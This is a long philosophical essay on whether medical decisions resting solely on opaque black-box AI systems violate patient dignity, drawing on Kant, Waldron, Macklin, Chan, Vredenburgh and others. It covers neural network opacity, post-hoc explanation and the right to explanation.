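# Human dignity and medical decisions made by black-box systems

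## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

Hospitals use computer systems trained on past patients' records to read scans, estimate risks and recommend treatments. Many of the most powerful are black boxes, meaning that no human can follow how the system gets from input to output well enough to explain why it gave a particular output. Some ethicists and lawmakers hold that a serious medical decision should not rest on such an output alone, because a patient's dignity entitles them to the reasons. Others answer that medicine has long used treatments nobody could explain, and that opaque systems may be more accurate and so save lives. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus or trend towards one.

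In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman has a small tumour in one lung that has not spread. Surgeons would ordinarily offer to remove it, but her hospital leaves the choice to a computer system. The system takes in her scan, breathing tests and medical history and returns one line: "do not operate, 0.82". The number is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the firmest advice against surgery. Her surgeon, who under the hospital's rules does not assess the case himself, tells her there will be no operation. When she asks why, he can list the data that went in and tell her how often the system was right in testing. But neither he nor the engineers who built the system can say what about her led to a score of 0.82 rather than 0.2.

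Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, start from a similar patient. Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months, until her granddaughter's birth. Her physician thinks chemotherapy is the better option. His algorithm, which is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years (a measure in which a year of poor health counts for less than a year of good health), recommends palliative care without giving a reason. He follows the recommendation because studies have shown that the algorithm does better on average than unaided physicians. IBM's Watson for Oncology, an earlier, real system, sorted treatments into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. The lung cancer case is a purer example than Alice's because the surgeon has no view of his own to set aside.

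### The argument

The surgeon has done nothing unkind, and the advice may well be sound. According to the argument, the hospital has wronged the patient all the same:

1. A consequential medical decision must respect the patient's dignity.
2. Respect for her dignity requires that someone can give her the reasons for the decision.
3. A black box supplies no reasons that anyone can pass on.
4. Under sole reliance there are no other reasons to give.
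5. So a consequential medical decision should not rest solely on a black box.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If nobody can get reasons out of the black box, and nobody has any others, then nobody can give her reasons, and by premise 2 that is a failure of respect. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word, most likely "reasons", changes its meaning during the argument.

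The other terms are easier to define. A consequential medical decision is a diagnosis, a choice of treatment, or a grant or refusal of care that seriously affects a patient's health or life. Human dignity is the worth that every person has equally, and treating anyone merely as a thing to process violates it. Sole reliance means that a system's output determines the decision and no human judges the case independently. The lung cancer case counts as sole reliance even though a surgeon is in the room, because he only passes on the result.

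Premise 2 requires only that someone *can* give her the reasons. A doctor who withholds them because a patient would rather not hear them shows no disrespect. According to the premise, she has a moral right to explanation, which is a moral claim to learn why a decision about her came out as it did. Whether any statute gives her a legal right to the same thing is a separate question. Contestability, a patient's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, is also separate, since the hospital could send her to another surgeon for a fresh assessment without anyone finding out where the 0.82 came from.

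Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, defends a closely related argument. Chan's "Core Claim" is that treating patients effectively, and with respect for their dignity and autonomy, requires the ability to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Some of the support Chan offers concerns only effectiveness, such as the point that a patient who understands why she is on a drug with bad side effects is more likely to keep taking it. That point doesn't support the five-step argument, because a comforting falsehood might keep her on the drug just as well without respecting her dignity.

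### How a network becomes opaque

The standard example of a black box is a neural network, which is a very long calculation built out of one small step. The step multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The first inputs (the x's) are the patient's data, such as her age or the brightness of each point in her scan. Many of these steps side by side form a layer, each layer feeds the next, and a final step converts the result to a number from 0 to 1.

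A program sets the weights, rather than a person. Engineers start with random weights, run thousands of past cases through the network, and compare each output with the answer that doctors have marked as correct. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats until the error stops falling. The result is a file of weights, often millions of them. The engineers know the network's layout and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they don't know what a given weight stands for, and often it stands for nothing that has a name.

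Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) uses the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to these particular weights; tiny changes in the data, even in the order of the cases, can produce a different network. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the finished network turns this input into this output. The lung cancer patient cannot get her answer because of inference opacity, which arises partly because no one can hold millions of weights in mind. The zero in the formula adds to the difficulty, because a step that passes on nothing for one patient may pass on a large number for another. The same lung volume can therefore push one patient's score up and another's down, depending on everything else in their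 records.

Muralidharan and colleagues go further and say it is impossible in principle to determine why a black box gave a particular output, because information about the function from inputs to outputs "is simply not available". That seems too strong for an ordinary network, since its weights are stored in a file and anyone who has the file can recompute the 0.82 exactly. Blackman and Veerapen give a better account, which is that even the most complex algorithm can be described completely, but the description may be too unwieldy for any human to understand. Premise 3 is then a claim about what people can currently understand, and research could change that.

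People also call a system opaque when its maker keeps the workings secret or its user lacks the training to follow them, but neither makes it a black box in the sense meant here. Even if a court ordered the maker to disclose the workings and the user took a course in statistics, the 0.82 would remain unexplained. The popular comparison with MRI scanners therefore does not quite work. The doctor who orders a scan may not understand the physics but, as Blackman and Veerapen observe, the radiologist who interprets it does.

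### Explanations and justifications

An explanation is information that lets someone understand why a particular decision came out as it did. For example, "The score was high because of her weak lungs" is an explanation if it is true. A justification consists of the reasons that make a decision good, whether or not they caused it, such as "With lungs as weak as hers, the operation would probably kill her."

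An explanation of a model's output can fail to justify it. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital that did very well at telling high-risk from low-risk patients on X-ray images, but did badly everywhere else. The images carried traces of the machine that had made them, and the hospital used one particular machine for its high-risk intensive-care patients. The X-ray machine therefore explains the model's outputs but doesn't justify them. Conversely, Muralidharan and colleagues point out that there may be sound reasons for a recommendation that played no part in how the algorithm arrived at it.

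Amann and colleagues also distinguish between knowing how a system reaches its results in general and knowing which features mattered for one prediction. The surgeon might have read that the system tends to give lung function a lot of weight, but that would not tell him whether it did so with this patient, which is what she asked.

One way to get an explanation is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for someone to read and check how it actually works. Suppose a scorecard gives two points for weak lungs, two for an earlier heart attack and one for being over 75, and rules out surgery at three points or more. A 67-year-old with weak lungs and an earlier heart attack scores four. Her surgeon can tell her this and explain that either problem alone would have left her below the cutoff. She may think the scorecard is crude, but she knows which rules led to the decision and can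 challenge them.

The other way is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a second method approximates, after the fact, what the black box did. For images this is often a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced the output. For a score like 0.82, one method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the gap between the patient's score and the average score among her features. With an average of 0.40, the gap of 0.42 might break down into +0.27 for lung function, +0.10 for age and +0.09 for the position of the tumour, less 0.04 because she never smoked. Even Hatherley and colleagues, who defend such methods, accept that they do not replicate how the black box reached its output, although the breakdown looks like a list of reasons.

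Most of what hospitals know about a black box is how often it is right. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Suppose a system reads the scans of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have lung cancer. If it flags 90 of those 100, its sensitivity is 90 per cent. If it clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, its specificity is also 90 per cent, but it has wrongly flagged the other 90, so half the people it flags are healthy. Figures like these can help to justify using the system, but they do not explain why it flagged or cleared any particular person.

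"Reasons" in premise 2 could mean an explanation or a justification. If it means an explanation, premise 3 is true almost by definition, and the argument depends on premise 2, which needs a defense of why dignity should require the causal history of a calculation. If it means a justification, premise 2 is much easier to accept, but premises 3 and 4 become doubtful, because the surgeon can offer the system's record. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) favors justification, on the grounds that patients care much more about how a treatment will affect their well-being and autonomy than about how it produces those effects. Muralidharan and colleagues agree that justification is what counts, but besides reliability they require that the decision fit the patient's own values and that she be able to see that it does.

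A defender of the argument probably does best with a reading close to theirs. On that reading, the patient is owed the considerations about *her* that count against the operation, in a form she can weigh against what she wants from the rest of her life. A success rate does not meet this requirement, because it is the same for every patient.

### What the conclusion rules out

Step 5 forbids relying solely on black boxes, but it doesn't forbid using them. An autonomous system decides without a clinician, while an assistive system advises a clinician who decides. The argument applies to an assistive system only where the clinician adds no judgement to its advice, and it is hard to say how much judgement is enough. Blackman and Veerapen similarly find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling and the case against black boxes with a human in the loop unconvincing. They complain that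 many authors write as if using AI meant using nothing else.

The stronger conclusion, that medicine should have no black boxes at all, has supporters. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2017 report from the AI Now Institute as recommending a ban on them in high-stakes decisions. The five steps lead to the stronger conclusion only with a further premise, for instance that clinicians will defer to the machine whatever the rules say. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it, makes that premise somewhat plausible. But the premise is a claim about psychology and does not follow from human dignity.

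Chan takes a position in between. A physician may use a black box as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, if the physician can confirm the result independently. Suppose the surgeon sees the 0.82, goes back to the breathing tests and finds that the operation would leave the patient too little working lung. He now has his own grounds, which he can explain to her, so premise 4 no longer applies. If he cannot confirm the result, Chan thinks he should generally not use the system.

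"Should not" is also ambiguous. It can express an absolute ban or a reason that other reasons may outweigh. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares moral reasons to forces in physics, each with a direction and a strength, so that what one ought to do depends on their sum. Chan clearly thinks the need for explanation can be outweighed, since one of the uses Chan permits is for patients in dire straits, who have little to lose and who give informed consent. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that greater accuracy may offset the loss of transparency even in decisions to withdraw treatment as futile. Opacity is especially awkward in these decisions because disputes often arise from uncertainty about whether the doctors think the treatment is hopeless or are rationing it.

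Amann and colleagues warn that leaving out explanation threatens core medical values, yet they would accept performance alone where no explanation is possible. Taken literally, that exception covers every true black box. Those who read "should not" as a reason that can be outweighed need to explain how much it weighs, while those who read it as absolute have to accept it however many lives the system would save.

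### Which premise each objection attacks

One reply, which disputes none of the premises, is that hospitals do not let black boxes make serious decisions by themselves. If so, the argument may be sound without showing that any actual practice is wrong.

Each of the remaining objections denies a premise. Some people deny premise 4 because they think a good record in trials is itself a reason the surgeon can give. Those who trust post-hoc explanations deny premise 3. A proposal from Muralidharan and colleagues for what they call Justifiable AI also conflicts with premise 3, but in a different way. In this hypothetical design, a second program writes out considerations that would support the recommendation, whether or not they helped to produce it, and the doctor and patient check them.

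Existing medical practice gives rise to an objection to Premise 2. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods although nobody can explain why it works. If this does not insult the patient, dignity may not require explanations. Chan considers this the best objection to the whole position.

Premise 1 faces two objections. In the objection from accuracy, critics accept that dignity matters but reject the "must". If the black box saves patients whom surgeons would lose, perhaps a hospital may use it even if that somewhat compromises the patients' dignity. Other critics make the more radical objection that "dignity" may not name anything definite enough for a decision to respect or violate.

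## What is human dignity, and is the idea precise enough to use?

According to premise 1, a consequential medical decision must respect the patient's dignity. To check whether a hospital has done that, we need to know what dignity is and what would violate it. In this argument, dignity means equal worth, an idea that owes most to the philosopher Immanuel Kant. In everyday speech, the word often means composure or self-respect, which a backless hospital gown can take away.

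### Kant on price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant divides things into those that have a price and those that have a dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as a broken hospital bed can be replaced by another of the same kind. A person has no equivalent, so admitting a new patient doesn't make up for the death of another. Kant traces this worth to people's rational nature, meaning their ability to set their own ends and govern themselves by moral law. It doesn't depend on merit or health, and *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* explains that, on Kant's view, nobody can lose any of it.

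Under Kant's Formula of Humanity, people must respond to this worth by treating humanity, in themselves and in others, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because Kant allows people to use each other as means. A patient uses her surgeon to get rid of a tumour, for example, and the surgeon uses her to earn a living. Kant objects when one person uses another in a way that the other could not possibly agree to. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender cannot agree to this plan, because it only works if he doesn't know about it.

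The lung cancer case only partly fits the formula. If the engineers built the system to keep patients like her alive, the hospital is not using her for anyone else's purposes, so "merely as a means" is not the obvious complaint. The other half of the formula fits better. A vet may treat a dog skilfully and entirely for its own good without owing it an explanation. The patient can complain that the hospital has cared for her in much the same way, even though she has plans of her own that bear on the decision.

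### Equal rank and the object formula

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a more concrete account in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012). "Dignity" once meant high office or noble rank, such as that of a bishop or a duke. Waldron argues that modern societies kept the high rank and gave it to everyone. Rank brings fairly definite entitlements, such as a hearing before others decide against you. He finds this standing in the courts, where a judge has to listen to a defendant's side and may not simply deal with him as one would with a rabid animal.

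Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." The drafters did not define dignity. *Is Dignity Still Necessary in Health Care?* lists later documents that refer to dignity as a value underlying medicine, including the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets out ethical principles for research on human beings.

German lawyers have done more to define the word. Their constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and they interpret this using the "object formula". *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the formula forbids reducing people to mere objects to achieve other people's goals. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied it in overturning a law that allowed the air force to shoot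 down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been treating the innocent people on board as mere objects in order to save others. On this reading, treating people this way violates their dignity no matter how many lives it saves.

It would be rash to apply that result directly to hospitals, because leaving a patient without an explanation is much less serious than killing her. The formula is also less precise than the airliner case suggests. In a 1970 judgment on wiretapping, the same court conceded that the formula can give only a general indication of where violations lie, because people are often mere objects of circumstances and even of the law.

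### The charge that dignity is useless

Macklin (2003) argued in a short BMJ editorial, *Dignity is a useless concept*, that appeals to dignity in medical ethics either restate a more precise idea vaguely or serve as slogans. People who call for "death with dignity", for example, want patients to have a say over life-sustaining treatment, which respect for autonomy already covers. Elsewhere the word stands in for confidentiality, or for a ban on abuse and discrimination. Macklin concluded that medical ethics could drop the word without losing anything.

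Doctors who speak of respecting autonomy mean letting patients make their own informed choices about treatment. This is more modest than Kant's autonomy, which is the capacity to bind oneself to the moral law. Dignity in the sense of equal worth is a status, rather than a choice or an ability to choose. It may explain why a patient's choices deserve respect. It may also place requirements on others that have nothing to do with choice, and Macklin's challenge is to name one.

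The psychologist Steven Pinker took up her case in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, a 2008 article in The New Republic attacking a volume about dignity from President George W. Bush's bioethics council. Pinker argued that ideas of the undignified vary with time and place, that people readily trade dignity for health, as when they have a colonoscopy, and that rulers have often justified repression in the name of dignity. He also found a contradiction in the volume between the claim that slavery is wrong because it takes away people's dignity and the claim that nothing can take dignity away.

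Most of Pinker's examples are about dignified bearing. A colonoscopy is embarrassing, but it doesn't change the patient's worth. There is also no contradiction in saying that dignity can be violated but not lost, if violating it means treating someone as if she lacked it. A slave owner puts a price on a person, but nothing is equivalent to her in value, even after the sale. Pinker's point that people trade dignity for other goods is harder to dismiss. If patients accept embarrassment for the sake of their health, they may accept a decision without an explanation for the same reason.

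The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser drew partly on her own experience as a cancer patient in her contribution to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008). She accuses Macklin of a double standard, since scholars also argue endlessly about the meaning of autonomy, justice and respect for persons. She adds that if the literature on dignity is thin, that is a reason to improve it. Paul Griffiths replied to Pinker in First Things' *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*, and according to Commonweal's summary, he also argued that autonomy is no more straightforward than dignity. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a later review of the debate, agrees and even finds some use in dignity's vagueness.

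This reply only partly defends the use of dignity. Philosophers may disagree about autonomy, but hospitals have turned it into questions that staff can answer, such as whether the patient was able to decide, whether the doctor told her the risks, and whether anyone put pressure on her. Nobody has a comparable set of questions for dignity, so those who rely on it still need to develop one.

Counterexamples are a better answer to Macklin than complaints about double standards. Dresser cites the psychologist Miles Bore, who observed that a patient might understand and agree to a procedure, have her records kept private, benefit from the result, and still lose dignity. Dresser's own examples include staff gossiping about a patient and students trooping into her room to study her. Pinker answers that avoiding such humiliations just means treating people as they wish, which is respecting their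 autonomy. But this stretches autonomy a long way, because failing to treat a patient as she wishes doesn't always violate her autonomy. She may, for example, wish her surgeon had a better sense of humour.

*Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* offers another counterexample to the claim that respecting people's worth means only respecting their autonomy. If that were true, a person who freely sold himself into slavery would suffer no affront to his dignity, which few people apart from some libertarians would accept. The article grants that people could stop using the word "dignity", because "intrinsic value" means the same thing, but they would still need the idea.

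### Patients who cannot choose

Infants have never made an informed choice, so they have no past or present autonomy to respect. *Dignity as recognition respect* (Ryan, 2026) examines the cases of three infants, Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup. All three had severe and irreversible brain damage and could not survive without life support. Doctors thought it unlikely that they were conscious but could not rule out pain. The parents wanted treatment to continue, but the High Court allowed the hospitals to withdraw it so that the children could die with dignity.

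It is not obvious how a ventilator could have violated that dignity. If dignity rests on reason, the infants had none to violate, and if it rests on being human or being loved, treatment took neither away. To solve this, Ryan borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of "recognition respect," which means giving something its proper weight when deciding what to do. On this account, treating an infant with dignity means weighing the important facts about him, such as his possible pain and his parents' love, and acting accordingly. Ryan concludes that continued treatment failed the infants because it risked pain for little or no benefit, and they could not consent to that risk.

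The account covers infants, but it comes close to saying that treating a patient with dignity means deciding well. Macklin could fairly ask what the word adds. Ryan answers that it keeps attention on the individual and calls for reverence, even where ordinary moral reasoning would reach the same outcome. That would not have helped a judge much in Charlie's case. A neurologist had offered an experimental therapy, and Savulescu argued that even a very small chance of improvement was enough to permit it. Ryan thinks the realistic hope was a slightly longer life with somewhat less time on a ventilator, and that this did not justify the risk. Savulescu and Ryan could both claim to weigh the facts properly, and Ryan accepts that the account cannot settle disputes about how much weight each fact deserves.

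Macklin also has a reply. She claims that dignity means no more than respect for persons *or* their autonomy, and respect for persons may cover more people than respect for autonomy does. The Belmont Report of 1979, a founding document of American research ethics, already treated protecting people with diminished autonomy as part of respect for persons. If that covers infants, Macklin can explain what doctors owe them without mentioning dignity. But "respect for persons" then plays the role Kant gave to dignity, and the remaining dispute is mostly about vocabulary. The case of infants still shows that respect for autonomy alone cannot explain everything doctors owe their patients.

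They are also a problem for some of dignity's defenders. As *Dignity in the care of older people* points out, Kant seems to make dignity depend on characteristics such as rationality, which some patients have lost or never had. Kant's interpreters disagree about this. Ryan cites Patrick Kain, who thinks Kant included every human being. The philosopher Suzy Killmister defines dignity as the capacity to uphold one's principles and accepts that infants lack it, though she still thinks they deserve moral consideration. If she is right, premise 1 does not apply to infants.

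Unconscious adults and people with advanced dementia usually once had wishes that a defender of autonomy can appeal to. If a nurse photographs an unconscious man for a joke and he never finds out, the defender can say that he would have refused. That can't be said of an infant, yet photographing an infant for a joke seems just as wrong. It also seems wrong for nurses to talk over a woman with advanced dementia as though she were not in the room, whether or not she once expressed a view about it. There is less agreement beyond such cases. Dresser notes in the President's Council on Bioethics volume that even its contributors may disagree about what dignified treatment means for people who are permanently unconscious or have advanced dementia.

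Families seem to have their own claim to be heard. Isaiah's mother asked the doctors to take account of what she had seen, without saying that they were completely wrong. Ryan thinks the doctors owed the parents a hearing as carers and as witnesses who may notice things that staff miss, although the parents could not overrule medical judgement about the prognosis. A mother's right to make choices about her own body does not explain this claim, because her child is the one being treated.

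If a black box had recommended switching off Isaiah's ventilator, his parents could have asked for the reasons on his behalf. For an unconscious patient with no family, premise 2 has to mean that the hospital can give the reasons to someone else who acts for her, such as an independent advocate or a judge.

### The patient who does not want to know

Suppose the woman with lung cancer tells her surgeon that she doesn't want to hear any reasons and that he should do what he thinks best. Respect for autonomy seems to require him to go along with this. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, whose full title includes the words "dignity of the human being", also protects the wish not to know. But the philosopher Rosamond Rhodes, in *Genetic Links, Family Ties, and Social Bonds* (1998), argued that people cannot base a right to genetic ignorance on autonomy, because autonomy is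 about making decisions, which ignorance hinders.

Even if Rhodes is right, forcing the reasons on a frightened patient would be an odd way to show respect. Dresser warns in the President's Council on Bioethics volume that clinicians sometimes leave patients with decisions they are not equipped to make, and that thoughtless appeals to autonomy can conflict with dignity.

Sole reliance complicates the woman's request, because she asked the surgeon to do what he thought best and he had no view of the case. A defender of autonomy can object that she agreed to one thing and got another, and can propose that the surgeon tell her beforehand that a computer will decide. If she still agrees, she has no further complaint based on autonomy. She has one based on dignity only if people cannot waive their claim to reasons, just as they cannot validly sell themselves into slavery. That is hard to believe,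 because a slave gives up all his later choices and she gives up very little. Premise 2 already allows her to decline the reasons, but it still requires that they exist, which matters if she later changes her mind and asks for them.

### What a usable test would need

Orwat and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody had yet worked out criteria for assessing whether an automated decision endangers human dignity. They listed what such criteria might have to specify, including when a system reduces a person to an object, when it humiliates or manipulates people, and when someone's consent counts. Without these criteria, regulators cannot judge a system before hospitals use it, and its makers cannot know what to avoid.

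They also describe what troubles people about full automation. The system usually uses only the numbers it has about a person, and it assesses her using categories built from other people's data. But that can't be the whole test, because most of modern medicine would fail it. A surgeon who quotes a survival rate relies on other people's data too, and so does the readable scorecard for lung surgery.

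Orwat and colleagues suggest defining in advance when a ban on automated decisions should apply. One possible condition is that those who use the system cannot explain to the people affected what its criteria are and how it weighs them. The score of 0.82 clearly meets that condition. This might work well as a legal rule, but it cannot support premise 2. If violating dignity *means* deciding without an explanation, then the premise is true by definition, and anyone who doubts the premise will reject the definition.

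A better test would need support that doesn't already assume a right to explanation. Inspectors would need to be able to apply it to a hospital's procedures before anyone complained, so it could not depend on whether a particular patient feels humiliated. It would also need to specify who receives the reasons when the patient can't. And it should help decide some cases that her consent cannot settle, since otherwise Macklin would be right that dignity adds nothing to respect for autonomy.

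Waldron's idea of rank suggests one possible test, which is whether someone responsible for the decision considered this patient's own circumstances and aims and can answer for the result. A surgeon who checks whether a survival rate applies to the woman in front of him passes, while the surgeon who reads out "do not operate, 0.82" fails. A hospital that gave an infant's parents only a number would also fail, even though the infant could never have consented or refused. The test is still rough because it doesn't specify how much consideration is enough. It also doesn't explain why a person of equal rank is owed an account of a decision rather than just a good decision.

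## Why would respect for dignity require an explanation?

A patient of equal rank can demand that a hospital treat her as well as it treats anyone else. It is less obvious that she can also demand reasons, especially if the treatment is good. Philosophers have offered several arguments that she can. Some of these arguments hardly mention dignity, and they do not all require the same kind of explanation.

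### Care from a doctor who can explain

Following the American Medical Association's code of ethics, Chan holds that doctors must provide effective care that respects patients' dignity and autonomy. If the Core Claim is right that such care requires being able to explain, then doctors should not simply pass on a black box's output, with two exceptions.

Chan's first reason for the Core Claim is that explanations can help patients who receive bad news. Some patients refuse to believe an upsetting diagnosis because they know too little about it, and a doctor who can explain it may persuade them to accept treatment that works. Patients also want answers for their own sake. Chan quotes a transplant survivor who got too little information and felt that the doctors "were deliberately hiding things from us".

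The second reason is that a doctor who doesn't know why the system recommends one treatment over another can list the side effects of each, but can't give the patient much help in choosing between them. He may also need to know roughly how a treatment works before he prescribes another drug for its side effects, in case that drug undermines the treatment.

Much of this supports effective care rather than dignity. Chan does suggest that a patient who lacks a sense of understanding loses some degree of dignity. But equal worth doesn't come in degrees, so "dignity" here seems to mean something closer to composure or self-respect.

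Chan is more convincing in saying that doctors should treat patients as partners and answer their questions, but a respectful answer need not be an explanation. Chan cites researchers who wrote that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits he doesn't know and promises to investigate than in one who dismisses the question. The lung cancer surgeon could admit that he doesn't know where the 0.82 came from, but he couldn't honestly promise to find out. At most, he could offer to assess the case himself. Chan's argument is weakest where it moves from answering respectfully to being able to explain the output.

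Chan's first exception is for patients whose situation is dire and who give informed consent, perhaps under further conditions like those for experimental therapies. The woman with lung cancer would not qualify, because her tumour is small and has a standard treatment.

This exception makes sense if an explanation is one benefit among others. It is harder to reconcile with dignity, because a dying patient has the same worth as a patient who will recover. Chan could say that the dying patient's consent justifies the exception, but a patient with a good outlook can consent too, so the exception would be much wider than Chan intends.

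The "co-pilot" exception, which covers results the doctor can confirm independently, might help catch mistakes. Chan cites an estimate that 5 per cent of American adults who seek outpatient care each year experience a diagnostic error. Chan suggests that inexperienced doctors, who may be the quickest to defer to the machine, could wait to use it until they have more experience. An experienced doctor who disagrees with the system can consult a colleague. If he still disagrees, he may follow his own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let her decide.

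Chan recognises that the rule has a drawback. Black boxes are attractive largely because they may find things that no doctor could find or check. If the surgeon rechecks the patient's records and finds no reason against operating, Chan would let him advise surgery, even though the system may have detected a real danger.

### Acting for one's own reasons

Another argument appeals to deliberative agency, a person's ability to form judgements and plans, and to act on them, for her own reasons. Exercising this ability takes knowledge. Someone choosing between a train and a plane to Amsterdam needs to know roughly how long each takes and what it costs. Similarly, the lung cancer patient needs information to choose between accepting the refusal, seeking a second opinion and asking about other treatments.

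According to one argument, a person has a moral right to an explanation when the missing knowledge matters to her central plans and some other person or institution has it or is responsible for providing it. Ignorance of Higgs particles doesn't give most of us this right, because nobody is to blame for it. Nor does a driver's ignorance of a blocked roundabout, because it will only make him late for a meeting. A patient seems to meet both conditions when a black-box system makes a medical decision about her, because the decision could shorten her life and the hospital chose the system. She would have the same right against a surgeon who made the decision himself and refused to explain it.

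The explanation a patient needs depends on what she means by "why". The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between asking "how come?" and "what for?". If someone asks a man why he ordered the vegetarian dish, he might say that his parents were vegetarians, which answers "how come?", or that eating less meat reduces emissions, which answers "what for?". Defenders of this argument think that patients mainly need answers of the second kind, because they can evaluate and dispute them.

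Defenders link explanation to dignity by comparing a failure to explain with lying, as in Kant's example of the false promise to repay a loan. The philosopher Rae Langton wrote that deceiving a person makes her "thing-like", and argued that failing to tell the whole truth can too. Defenders extend the point to a hospital that ignores a patient's request for reasons or answers it in jargon, which leaves her unable to make a proper choice about what to do next. This argument is much closer to Kant's Formula of Humanity than anything in Chan's.

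The comparison is also the argument's weakest step. The borrower gives the lender a false belief, but a surgeon who truthfully tells his patient that nobody can explain the score does not deceive her. She can even take the lack of an explanation into account, for example by insisting on a second opinion. A defender can fairly complain that the hospital caused her ignorance by choosing a system that nobody understands, but that choice deprives her of useful information without deceiving her.

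It is also unclear whether a network's output is based on the right kind of reasons. The network's weights are among the causes of the 0.82, but citing them explains how the output came about rather than what it is for. *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor 2023) argues that the explanations people want for moral reasons are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes instead.

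Defenders of the argument answer that every system involves people who can give their reasons, such as the engineers who chose the training data and the managers who bought the system. But a manager can only tell the patient why the hospital uses the system, not why the system advised against her operation. If the manager's answer is enough, this argument supports much less than premise 2, at least if premise 2 requires considerations about *her*.

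### Standing up for oneself in an institution

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officials arrest Josef K. without telling him what he has done, and a year later they execute him. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the story to introduce people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to express their wants and values to decision-makers, plan around the rules, and challenge mistakes. Josef K. cannot do any of this. Her real-life example is a group of teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs after a complex, proprietary model rated them poorly. They could find nobody to explain why.

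Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. A proposed right must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. She argues that a right to explanation meets these conditions in institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchical institution, some people have authority over others, and no one person knows all the rules and relevant facts. An institution is non-voluntary if people can't avoid its coercive or manipulative power, or if it distributes goods that matter for justice and are too valuable to do without.

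A health insurer fits this description well. It makes rules about which treatments it will pay for, and few patients could pay for cancer surgery themselves. A hospital is harder to classify, because patients can refuse treatment and leave, but they would then go without the operation they need. When a hospital decides whether a patient may have surgery that could save her life, as in the lung cancer case, it seems to count as non-voluntary. Vredenburgh's argument is weaker when a doctor only recommends a treatment and the patient can choose another, and it hardly applies to a cosmetic clinic.

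Vredenburgh asks institutions to outline their rules, give the reasons for them, explain in general terms how people can satisfy them, and provide free experts to help. They don't have to explain how they reached each decision. Suppose the hospital tells the lung cancer patient that it doesn't operate on people with very weak lungs because too many of them die afterwards, and that exercise sometimes helps. She can then ask whether someone recorded her breathing test wrongly, or exercise for a month and ask for another assessment.

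Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer some critics who think that evidence of a mistake would be enough without an explanation. Several employers rejected Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for jobs he was qualified to do. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer to notice this for them, and they may not realise there is anything to challenge unless someone tells them why an employer uses the test. Similarly, learning that the position of her tumour raised her score would not help the patient much unless she also learned why the position matters.

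The weakest step is the claim that an outline of the rules is enough. In one of Vredenburgh's examples, the Australian government used an algorithm to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it wrongly sent debt notices to many seasonal workers. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing anything else about their own notices.

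That worked because the method was simple. For a neural network, any outline of the rules is an approximation, and it may leave out whatever counted against this particular patient. She might exercise for a month and score 0.82 again. When the stakes are high and the decision concerns harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh thinks the right to an explanation forbids opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to satisfy the rules. When the decision concerns benefits, she accepts more abstract explanations. A defender who applies this to surgery has to say whether an operation is an entitlement.

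*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh would accept part of this, since she says that explaining why an office refused someone's benefits cannot overturn the decision if there is no appeals process. The lung cancer patient may need an explanation of the decision less than she needs a second surgeon with the power to reverse it.

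Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on fairness and legitimacy rather than dignity, but her argument helps fill the gap in Waldron's account of dignity as equal rank. If equal rank entitles people to a hearing before others decide against them, they need to know the case they have to answer.

### Seeing how a decision fits one's values

Muralidharan and colleagues begin with the fact that the best treatment depends partly on what the patient cares about. In one of their examples, Hal and Sal are equally ill with cancer and have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each of them another six months but cause significant suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and isn't waiting for anything, whereas Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months. So chemotherapy may well be right for Sal but wrong for Hal.

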